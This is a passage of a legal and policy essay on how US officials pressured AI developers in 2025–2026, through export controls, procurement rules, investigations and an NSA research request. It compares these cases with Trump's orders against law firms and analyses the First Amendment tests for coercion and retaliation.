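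OpenAI agreed the next day. It said it did so because this was the quickest way to a general release, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that the models would go on general sale on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted".

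The official was right about the formal position. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and barred mandatory federal licensing. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure. OpenAI had seen the government use those tools two weeks before receiving its own request. No one had ordered OpenAI to agree, but refusing would have looked risky.

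The request also suggests that officials did not act against Anthropic only to punish it. OpenAI had agreed to a deal with the Pentagon when Anthropic would not, so a government interested only in punishing Anthropic had no reason to delay OpenAI's product. Officials did treat the companies unequally, sending OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order with penalties after it. But officials say they had first asked Anthropic to cooperate, and both cases are consistent with an administration that had become worried about hacking and was improvising its procedure.

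### Conditions on civilian contracts

Officials have also used purchasing rules, which apply to many companies at once without naming any. On 23 July 2025, Trump used his general authority over federal agencies to sign the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which allows agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and to admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules and did not fix the problem, the vendor must pay to remove the system.

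The order's stated reason was accuracy. It describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, and any buyer might reasonably reject such a product. But the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that a model should not incorporate. Trump said when he signed it that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

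A developer therefore has to guess what a neutral answer would be on subjects where the government has already taken a side. Washington State's employees faced similar uncertainty under the loyalty oaths in *Baggett v. Bullitt*. People who cannot tell what a rule covers tend to avoid anything it might cover, so a developer may make its chatbot give bland answers or refuse questions about race altogether.

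The guidance that followed was milder than the rhetoric. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to collect each vendor's acceptable use policy, its summary of how the model works and performs, its user guides, and a contact for complaints about biased output. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or a description of the outputs that safety filters restrict, but they should avoid demanding secret technical data. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it as too lenient, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. By May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) had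 passed the requirements on to its contracting staff.

That guidance requires a company to hand over its usage policy, but not to give up any restriction in it. On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the GSA proposed a contract clause that would have gone further. Contractors would have had to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not have refused to answer because of the vendor's own policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* summed up the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden". The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove limits from a contract, whereas this draft would also have covered refusals built into the model.

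The draft clause is dated February 2026, so the GSA may well have written it before the government's break with Anthropic on the 27th. The timing still looks suspicious, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* introduced the draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The agency did, however, give way when contractors complained. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explained that the version of 17 June dropped both provisions and limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and to features that the vendor already sells commercially.

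The same revision made the neutrality rule stricter. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model complies, whereas the March draft required only "commercial efforts". The government could test a model without warning against its own benchmarks, which it would have to disclose only if it used the results against the contractor. However, the new text no longer mentions diversity, equity and inclusion. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that a contractor would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and that its liability for removal costs would be capped. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed some of the changes on 3 August but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased introduction.

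Such a clause would put pressure on AI developers indirectly, through the contractors that resell their models. A software firm that sells an agency access to someone else's model would be responsible for how that model behaves, so it would press the developer to adjust it. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to discuss built-in safety guardrails with their AI providers now and to keep a record of government-related questions that models decline. A developer that trains one model for everybody might then change what the public gets to keep a small federal customer. Alternatively, a vendor could configure a version for agencies and leave the public one alone, since Vought's guidance allows for instructions added on top of a base model.

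The case for the order is that a purchaser can specify what it buys. The rules apply to friendly and unfriendly companies alike, and Trump accepts in the text that government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. This defence is stronger for the accuracy requirement than for the list of disfavoured ideas, which reads more like a political position than a specification.

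### Investigations

An investigator can burden a company without proving anything, because staff have to find documents, executives have to prepare testimony, and the company has to tell investors about the risk. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Donald Trump last when asked to compare recent presidents' records on antisemitism. He relied on the state's consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive business practices, to demand internal records about how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers. He also suggested that the companies might lose the federal legal protection that websites have for content supplied by others.

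Bailey's official reason was that companies might be advertising neutral products while secretly rigging them. If he had evidence of rigging, he could properly bring a consumer protection case. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and an attorney general has no correct ranking to compare it with. The easiest response for a developer is to make its chatbot refuse questions about living politicians, and users would have no way of knowing why.

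The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has a stronger case that it is doing its ordinary work. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

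The FTC began scrutinizing AI companies before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Under the Biden administration, it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to supply information on their investments and partnerships. In September 2025, the agency asked seven companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). In June 2026, a group of states began investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users, days after the company filed to sell shares, according to Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

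Even an honest FTC inquiry can discourage companies from making safety commitments. The agency's main power is over unfair and deceptive practices, and a company that publishes a safety promise and then breaks it may have deceived its customers. A company can avoid that risk by promising nothing. Developers also have a reason not to describe their models' failures in detail, because investigators can use those reports as evidence. Any enforcement of promises has these effects, but customers who rely on the promises would be worse off without it. Enforcement becomes pressure on speech if the agency investigates companies that have annoyed the administration but not others with similar records.

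### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Anthropic had also just published new results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. No law or formal order has been reported as the basis for the request.

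The companies responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They accepted part of what the agency wanted, secrecy about dangerous results, but announced no pause and did not publicly accept the rest.

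A request like this affects speech more directly than a limit on sales, because researchers publish their findings for others to check and build on. A mathematician at one of these companies might now avoid a whole subject for fear of a call from the NSA, which has a great deal of informal influence over companies that want government contracts and clearances. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since others will make the same discoveries elsewhere (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

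The security reason is unusually plausible. Encryption protects banking, medical records and military communications, and publishing a working attack before anyone has replaced the vulnerable systems could do real damage. Security researchers already delay publishing flaws in ordinary software for that reason. But a pause on all research is much broader than a delay in publishing one result, and the NSA also has its own interest in knowing about weaknesses that others don't.

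### Pressure in the other direction under Biden

Officials pressed AI companies before Trump returned to office, but usually for more safety measures. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside testers, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. More companies joined later. No statute required the commitments, but Congress and the White House were openly discussing regulation, and a company that refused to join would have stood out.

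In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of their safety tests to the government. For most models, the duty applied only if training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for steering industry towards national defence. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to secure supplies, not to supervise software. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions.

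The Biden and Trump administrations have used similar methods. The promises Anthropic made in June 2026, on testing before release and sharing information about safeguards, closely resemble those of July 2023. In both years, officials obtained promises they had no clear power to order. A company could fear offending Biden's White House by resisting a safety rule, or Trump's by insisting on one. A developer who thought the risks were exaggerated therefore had some reason in 2023 not to say so.

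But Biden's reporting duty was a published rule that applied to any company above a numerical threshold. Lutnick's letter was private, named one company, and gave no standard that Anthropic or a rival could use to tell what would be allowed. Companies that refused in 2023 also risked much less, because nobody was threatening to take their main product off the market that evening. Pressure to add safety commitments can be unlawful or unwise, but it doesn't deter companies from making them.

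### Which cases show a retaliatory motive?

The Missouri letters are the clearest attempt to discourage speech among these cases, because Bailey said he wrote them in response to the chatbots' unflattering answers about Trump. Only the supply chain risk designation has comparable evidence, in public posts by the officials who ordered it. "Retaliation" is a slightly imprecise word for the letters, since Bailey objected to a product's output rather than a company's criticism of the government.

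The export controls were probably meant to regulate Anthropic rather than punish it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* rightly argues that it is bad policy to control one "disfavored firm" because of a third party's claim and without published criteria. The dispute with the Pentagon may also have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic. But Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls concerned hacking and model releases. If he had wanted to punish the company for its position on surveillance and weapons, he could have demanded that it give way during the 18 days its best products were switched off, and there is no sign that he did. EFF, which is sure that the Pentagon retaliated, leaves open whether the controls were further punishment or "simply a misguided security measure".

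OpenAI's delayed release and the NSA's request also have plausible security reasons, and there is no evidence in either case that officials were responding to a company's criticism. The "woke AI" order is harder to classify. It serves a real interest in accurate products and singles out no company for anything it has said, but its stated purpose includes opposing a set of opinions. Developers have more to fear from how agencies apply the order than from its text, and the GSA's undisclosed benchmarks would make it difficult to see how agencies are applying it.

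The public record contains too little evidence to judge the motives behind the FTC's inquiry and the GSA's March draft. The FTC could have acted on consumer complaints or on a call from the White House, and its subpoenas would look the same either way. Its internal authorisation for the inquiry, and a list of the companies with similar incidents that it chose not to question, would be much better evidence. An early version of the GSA draft could show whether the ban on refusals was there before Anthropic said no.

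## How can punishing one company deter the others?

When the government punishes one AI company, the others may never learn whether officials acted in good faith. They still have to judge whether they could be punished too, and whether the limits they set on their own products are worth that risk. A simple calculation shows how one punishment can change the decisions of companies that officials have never threatened.

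### The choice as a calculation

A usage restriction has some value to the company that sets it. It may reassure customers, help to keep employees, or prevent an accident that the company would have to answer for. If the government will buy only without the restriction, refusing costs the company the contract. Refusing may also lead to wider punishment, such as a blacklisting that drives away other customers. The company does better by keeping the restriction if

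*V* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *V* is what the restriction is worth to the company, *C* is the value of the lost contract, *p* is the probability that refusing leads to wider punishment, and *L* is the loss that this punishment would cause.

In this hypothetical example, a company values the restriction at $300 million and the contract at $200 million, and a blacklisting would cost it $3 billion. If it can lose only the contract, the company refuses to drop the restriction, because it values the restriction more. But the difference is only $100 million, one thirtieth of the cost of a blacklisting, so the company yields once it thinks the probability of a blacklisting is higher than about 3.3%. If it expects courts to restore half the loss, a blacklisting would cost $1.5 billion and the threshold rises to about 6.7%.

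Punishing one company raises the others' estimate of *p*. Before any developer has been blacklisted, executives might put the probability at 1%, which adds $30 million to the cost of refusing. After seeing it happen to a competitor, they might put it at 10%, which adds $300 million and makes the company yield, even if it expects to recover half the loss in court. The government can therefore change the decisions of other companies without confronting them.

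### What the calculation leaves out

Executives can't reliably tell a 3% risk from a 7% risk. People judge risks by impression, and a vivid recent example can make an unlikely danger feel likely. A company may also fear a ruinous loss more than *p* × *L* implies, since the formula equates a small chance of bankruptcy with a modest but certain loss.

The formula also assumes that the company either refuses or gives in, but Anthropic did some of each, dropping most of its restrictions and keeping two. Its leaders presented those two as matters of conscience, and *V* has no useful upper limit for someone who will not sell a product for a given use at any price.

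Yielding is also risky, because officials who win one concession may ask for another, or punish the company anyway. The company should therefore consider how much refusing *adds* to the risk of punishment. If it expects a 5% chance of blacklisting when it refuses and 4% when it complies, refusing adds only one percentage point, or $30 million in expected losses, and in the example above it should refuse. For the same reason, companies have little reason to obey a government that punishes at random, even if they all fear it.

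### The orders against law firms

The closest comparison is with the large law firms that Trump targeted in 2025. In March and April he signed executive orders against five of them, citing clients they had represented and lawyers they had employed. For example, he cited Perkins Coie's work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the four orders that reached the courts would restrict the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspend their lawyers' security clearances, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. The disclosure rule threatened the firms' income from private clients, much as Hegseth's secondary boycott threatened Anthropic's.

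| Firm | Trump's order (2025) | Response | Terms or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Sued | Judge Beryl Howell struck the order down on 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Settled on 20 March | $40 million of free legal work |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Sued | Judge John Bates struck the order down on 23 May |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | Sued | Judge Richard Leon struck the order down on 27 May |
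| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Sued | Judge Loren AliKhan struck the order down on 27 June |
| Skadden, Willkie, Milbank | None | Settled between 28 March and 2 April | $100 million of free legal work each |
| Cadwalader | None | Settled on 11 April | $100 million of free legal work |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | None | Settled on 11 April | $125 million of free legal work each |

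The nine firms that settled promised a combined $940 million of work for causes that they and Trump both supported, such as helping veterans and combating antisemitism. Several also agreed to give up diversity policies. Trump said that Paul Weiss had agreed to be politically neutral in choosing its clients.

Eight of the nine firms that settled had no order against them, while four of the five firms with orders sued. This is partly because a firm that Trump had already punished could try to recover its losses by suing, while a firm he had not yet punished could avoid losses by settling. A firm without an order would also have struggled to sue, because courts require a concrete injury. The comparison is limited because the public record doesn't show how many firms quietly turned down a deal.

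Settling with Trump has not clearly protected the law firms. Johnson (2025), in *Trump’s deals with law firms ...*, reported that veteran lawyers doubted the deals were legally valid. The District of Columbia Bar's ethics committee later questioned whether such agreements were ethical, according to The Bulwark's *Big Law’s Big Choice*. It is unclear how much of the promised work the firms have done, though Bloomberg Government's *Big Law’s Trump Deals Pose Ongoing Risks, Keker Leaders Warn* notes that Kirkland & Ellis has worked on trade deals for the government. Mike Masnick wrote on the technology blog Techdirt that by July 2026 the deals were causing a new fight with Trump (Masnick, Cushing and Bode, *executive orders*).

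The firms that sued won every case in the trial courts. Judge Howell wrote that the Perkins Coie order cast "a chilling harm of blizzard proportion across the entire legal profession". Judge Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, found that the order against Jenner & Block "seeks to chill legal representation the administration doesn't like".

The government appealed. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would abandon the appeals, then changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. In April it asked the court to judge each section of the orders separately, so that some might survive, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. A three-judge panel heard the case on 14 May, the latest reported step in the appeals. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push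 to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) concluded that the government had gained little ground.

At the hearing, government lawyer Abhishek Kambli focused on security clearances. The Texas Lawbook reported that he relied on *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision in which the same court held that courts cannot review such matters. According to Law360, he argued that this would be true even if a president revoked someone's clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe.

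That argument could affect AI companies, because a supply chain risk designation is also a security judgement, and Judge Neomi Rao sat on both this panel and Anthropic's. Trial judge Amir Ali had already rejected a version of the argument in the case of Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer whose security clearance was revoked by a presidential memorandum in March 2025. Ali accepted that courts may not second-guess predictions about national security, but held that they may examine how the government reached its decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. He found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for the clients he represented. The government has appealed that ruling too.

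### What strengthens the deterrent

Vague standards deter more than the conduct officials object to, because companies that cannot tell what is prohibited also avoid conduct that may be allowed. Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise manipulate it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that if the specific terms in this list do not limit the general one, almost any condition on a product's use could qualify. Even a software provider's routine collection of performance data might count. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the designation, so other suppliers cannot assume that a court will read the statute as narrowly as the foundation did.

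Punishing one company without notice also makes others more cautious. A company that expects a warning can wait for it before explaining itself or giving way, but one that expects no warning has to be careful all the time. Zaid had no individual hearing before he lost his clearance, and he waited nine months for a court to block the decision. Anthropic did receive an ultimatum, but its designation letters arrived while it was still negotiating.

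Customers can do more damage than the government, and can do it before any judge has ruled. Within days of Trump's order, Paul Weiss told a court that a client had dismissed the firm because of the order. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that a long fight with the government would have destroyed the firm. The firm's leaders thought that even if it won in court, clients would still believe it was out of favour with the government. Anthropic reported similar nervousness outside the defence sector. According to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation's summary of its evidence, financial institutions, a national grocery chain and a pharmaceutical company had become reluctant to start or continue working with it.

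AI developers are also vulnerable because they depend on investors to pay for computing power. A prospective investor may ask for a lower price even if they doubt that a blacklisting is lawful or likely. This raises *L*, and no injunction can fully reverse the increase.

Competitors make the threat more credible and increase the damage. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump War on Big Law Exposes Wall Street Firms' Soft Underbelly* (2025), Yale law professor John Morley explained why firms that depend on corporate deals felt more pressure to settle than firms that depend on litigation. Paul Weiss, Skadden, Willkie and Milbank had built their businesses by hiring star lawyers, whom rivals would probably poach during a long fight. In AI, a rival can take the contract. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because OpenAI was willing to sign.

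Rachel Cohen, a former Skadden associate, and the law professor Kevin Cope described the law firms' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would all have been safer if none had settled, but each had a reason to settle while others held out. AI suppliers are in a similar position. If they all insisted on the same restriction, the Pentagon would have to accept it or go without their AI, and no supplier might lose a contract for refusing to drop it.

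### What weakens it

A company may gain customers who admire it for resisting government pressure. At least 11 large companies moved work away from law firms that had settled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Daily Beast's *Big Companies Are Running From Law Firms That Caved to Trump*. In a case about its purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard, Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher, which had settled, with Jenner & Block, which had sued. But Microsoft said it still used Simpson Thacher for other work, as Best Law Firms' *Law Firms Grapple With the 'Trump Effect'* notes. The benefit is probably smaller for AI companies. Clients hire litigators to fight, so a firm's courage is part of what they pay for, while most businesses that buy an AI model want it to work and remain available.

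Employees can also make it harder for a company to give in, by protesting or quitting. More than 1,500 law firm associates signed an open letter calling on their employers to take a stand, and several lawyers left Skadden and Paul Weiss after the deals. But Jeffrey Lowe, a legal recruiter, told the ABA Journal that partners were also leaving firms that had fought back, because of the uncertainty. AI researchers are scarce and many hold strong views about military uses of their work, so a developer's staff may have more influence than a law firm's.

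An injunction reduces a company's losses if it arrives before customers leave. Judges temporarily blocked at least part of each of the four law firm orders within six days of Trump's signature. Anthropic waited about four weeks for its injunction in California, and that injunction left the Section 4713 designation in force. Not every company can count on getting one. In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to block an order that makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", finding that the challengers had not shown that the order likely violated free-speech rights, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

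The government's threat is also weaker when it needs the company's product. Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and agencies sought access to Mythos while the dispute was still in court. A supplier the government depends on can reasonably expect a shorter or milder punishment. That protection lasts only while the product is hard to replace, and by September 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude for most of its classified work.

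### Why safety commitments may be easier to deter than speech

People can often see when speech stops. Reuters found that the number of major law firms challenging government policies in court had fallen sharply, and that by the end of July 2025, 46 of the 50 highest-grossing firms had removed or edited diversity material on their websites. Reporters could count these changes because court dockets are public and copies of old web pages survive. But people outside an AI company can't see the restrictions its lawyers left out of a draft contract, or the safety policies its managers discussed and decided not to write.

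A company also loses less by giving up a restriction it never announced. Suppose that $60 million of the $300 million in the earlier example is the cost of the embarrassment of publicly abandoning a promise. A company that never made the promise avoids that embarrassment, so the restriction is worth $240 million to it, only $40 million more than the contract. It gives up the restriction when the probability of punishment reaches about 1.3%, compared with 3.3% for a company that has already made a public commitment. Pressure should therefore do more to prevent new commitments than to undo existing ones.

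Unlike most speech, a restriction can also directly prevent a sale, so managers who drop one can tell themselves, perhaps truthfully, that they did so for commercial reasons. If fear did play a part, there may be no document that shows it and no one who will sue.

Companies may keep some commitments privately. A manager at one law firm said that it continued its free legal work, but confidentially. An AI company could similarly train a model to refuse certain tasks without announcing it. That would preserve some of the safety benefit, but customers and legislators could not hold the company to a limit they didn't know about.

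### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

The law firms' experience supports the calculation's central prediction that punishing a few companies can influence others that officials have not acted against. It also shows that losing private customers can matter more than the order itself, and that favourable rulings do not stop others from settling. Five firms settled on 11 April, after judges had already blocked parts of three orders.

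Motive was much easier to prove in the law firm cases, because Trump's orders named the firms' clients and former employees, and he was not trying to buy anything from the firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) quotes their lawyer, Paul Clement, who could argue simply that Trump had punished WilmerHale "for representing clients and causes he dislikes". Anthropic had refused a contract term, which gave the government another explanation for its actions. A future AI company is likely to have the same difficulty proving motive, because disputes over safety commitments tend to begin as disputes over sales.

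Lawyers also have protections that AI developers lack. Their clients have a constitutional interest in choosing their own counsel, and Ali relied partly on that interest in Zaid's case. Bar associations can defend members who are afraid to sue, as the American Bar Association did in June 2025 when it brought its own case alleging that the administration had a general policy of intimidation. More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, so each signatory ran little risk of being the next target. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so any that speaks up is conspicuous.

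An AI developer also has bargaining power that no law firm had, because it is one of only a handful. The government could do without Perkins Coie indefinitely, but it may not be able to do without the best available model for long. An AI company is therefore safest when its product is clearly better than its rivals'. A company that is slightly behind, with a large government contract and a funding round to complete, has the most reason to give in quietly.

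## When does pressure on a company violate the First Amendment?

Companies that give in quietly seldom end up in court. When a company does sue, the legal test depends on how officials applied the pressure. The Supreme Court has separate tests for threats, retaliation, the treatment of government contractors, and conditions on public money. A plaintiff can rely on several at once. Under most of them, motive is the hardest thing to prove.

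### When a request becomes a threat

Officials often press private companies to change their speech or conduct without formally ordering them to. Lawyers call this jawboning, and much of it is legal. A governor may call a chatbot dangerous and urge schools to drop it, because no government could work if its officials had to stay neutral about their own policies. But officials may not threaten to use their powers against a company in order to suppress speech.

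The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18 and asked for their "cooperation". It also told them that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. After a police officer visited one distributor to ask what it had done about the lists, the distributor withdrew the titles, and four publishers sued.

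The state admitted that several of the titles were not legally obscene. The Court held that Rhode Island was running a system of informal censorship. This was worse than prosecution in one respect, because the publishers got no hearing before the commission listed their books and could not make a judge review the list.

Intimidating a book distributor directly suppresses the speech it carries. The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned insurers, which don't carry other people's speech. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, offered its members insurance policies that Lloyd's of London and another company underwrote. At least one policy broke state law by covering intentional crimes.

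According to the NRA, Vullo met Lloyd's executives shortly after the Parkland school shooting in February 2018 and told them she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she wrote to insurers and banks, encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties in May. Its board minutes recorded that her investigation had turned the gun issue into a "regulatory, legal, and compliance matter".

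In NRA v. Vullo, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA against Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator. A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Vullo could not excuse herself on the grounds that the insurance policies were illegal, or that selling insurance is not speech, if her purpose was to silence the NRA. The Court also noted that pressure on insurers can be effective because they have little stake in the NRA's message and little reason to take risks for it. A defence contractor that uses an AI company's model likewise has little stake in that company's speech and little reason to take risks for it.

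Many lower courts distinguish persuasion from a threat by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Congressional Research Service observes that the line is not always clear. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in *Vullo* against treating these factors as a checklist, because the appeals court had erred by examining each of Vullo's acts separately.

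Two cases show how the factors work. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), an Illinois sheriff wrote to credit card companies to get them to stop processing payments for a website's adult ads. The court ruled against him because he had invoked his office and hinted at legal trouble, even though he did not regulate the companies. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Amazon to stop promoting a book she considered dangerous COVID-19 misinformation. The court treated her letter as persuasion because she had no power to punish Amazon on her own and had made no specific threat.

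The White House's request to OpenAI in June 2026 is harder to classify. No one has reported an explicit threat, but Anthropic's models were still off the market at the time. Even if OpenAI had no real choice, it would not necessarily have a First Amendment claim. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in *Vullo* that governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law, so a plaintiff must also explain how the coercion violated someone's freedom of speech. Delaying a product for security tests may not violate it. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is closer to *Bantam Books*, because it would affect what researchers could discover and publish.

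*Vullo* also has a practical limit. The justices assumed that the NRA's account was true, and The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) noted that the NRA would have to prove it at trial. But in 2025 an appeals court dismissed the claim before trial because Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. Officials who copy her methods now will find that defence harder to use.

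### Proving that officials caused the decision

A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) without ruling on whether any official had violated the First Amendment. Two states and five social media users alleged that the Biden White House, health officials, the FBI and other agencies had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. White House staff had sent Facebook angry messages, and officials had talked publicly about changing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits.

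The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, had started doing so before much of the pressure, and sometimes turned officials down. Each plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular restriction to particular officials' pressure on that platform about that subject. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction rather than damages, they also had to show that such pressure was likely to lead to restrictions again, but the officials' contacts with the platforms had since declined.

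Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to White House pressure, but Facebook had begun restricting her pages before almost all of its relevant exchanges with the White House. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought she had proved enough. He read Facebook's replies as those of a company anxious to please officials who could hurt it, and considered the pressure subtler than Vullo's but no less coercive.

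Barrett's demand for specific evidence is reasonable, since a court should not blame officials for everything a platform does after hearing from them. But it makes quiet pressure very hard to challenge, because large companies nearly always have several reasons for a decision. The company that gave in holds the documents that would show the real reason, and it may prefer not to sue a government it still has to deal with.

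AI developers adjust their models constantly, so users would find it even harder to prove what caused a change. Suppose a chatbot stops ranking presidents some months after the Missouri attorney general's letters. The developer may have feared the attorney general, wanted fewer complaints, or changed its training for an unrelated reason without noticing the effect. A user who liked the old answers could hardly find out which. The developer would be a much better plaintiff because it knows why it acted, but it would have to swear in court that it had let an official dictate a change to its product.

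*Vullo* and *Murthy* together leave some people with no remedy. A victim of past pressure may be unable to get damages if the law was unclear at the time, and may be unable to get an injunction if the officials have stopped.

### Retaliation, and the defence that officials would have acted anyway

A company that officials punish directly can bring a retaliation claim without having to prove what went on inside another business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the usual three-part test, which requires that the company engaged in protected activity, that the government's action would chill a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the government's decision.

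Some unpleasant actions do not satisfy the second element. In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), a college's governing board formally reprimanded one of its elected members for publicly attacking it. The Supreme Court held that the reprimand alone did not violate his rights, since elected officials have to expect criticism from colleagues. Although a company is not an elected colleague, an official who only insults it online has probably not retaliated in the legal sense either.

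Most retaliation cases depend on the government's motive. The leading decision is *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, told a radio station about his school's new dress code for staff. The school board then declined to renew his contract, citing both his call to the station and obscene gestures he had made at two pupils.

The Supreme Court thought an employee should not escape dismissal for misconduct just because he had also said something controversial, so it divided the burden of proof. The employee must show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

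The government must show that it *would* have acted for a legitimate reason anyway. Showing only that it *could* have is not enough, as Judge Lin noted, because officials can nearly always find such a reason afterwards. A memorandum dated before the speech is therefore much stronger evidence than an explanation that lawyers wrote later. Plaintiffs rely on evidence such as action taken soon after the speech, hostile remarks by the decision-makers, skipped procedures, and gentler treatment of others in the same position.

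Hostile remarks by officials are not always enough to prove a First Amendment violation. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), federal unions challenged an executive order that ended collective bargaining at many agencies. The White House had attacked the unions in talking points that accompanied the order. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that Trump would have issued the order anyway, because the order itself contained no such language and had a plausible national security purpose.

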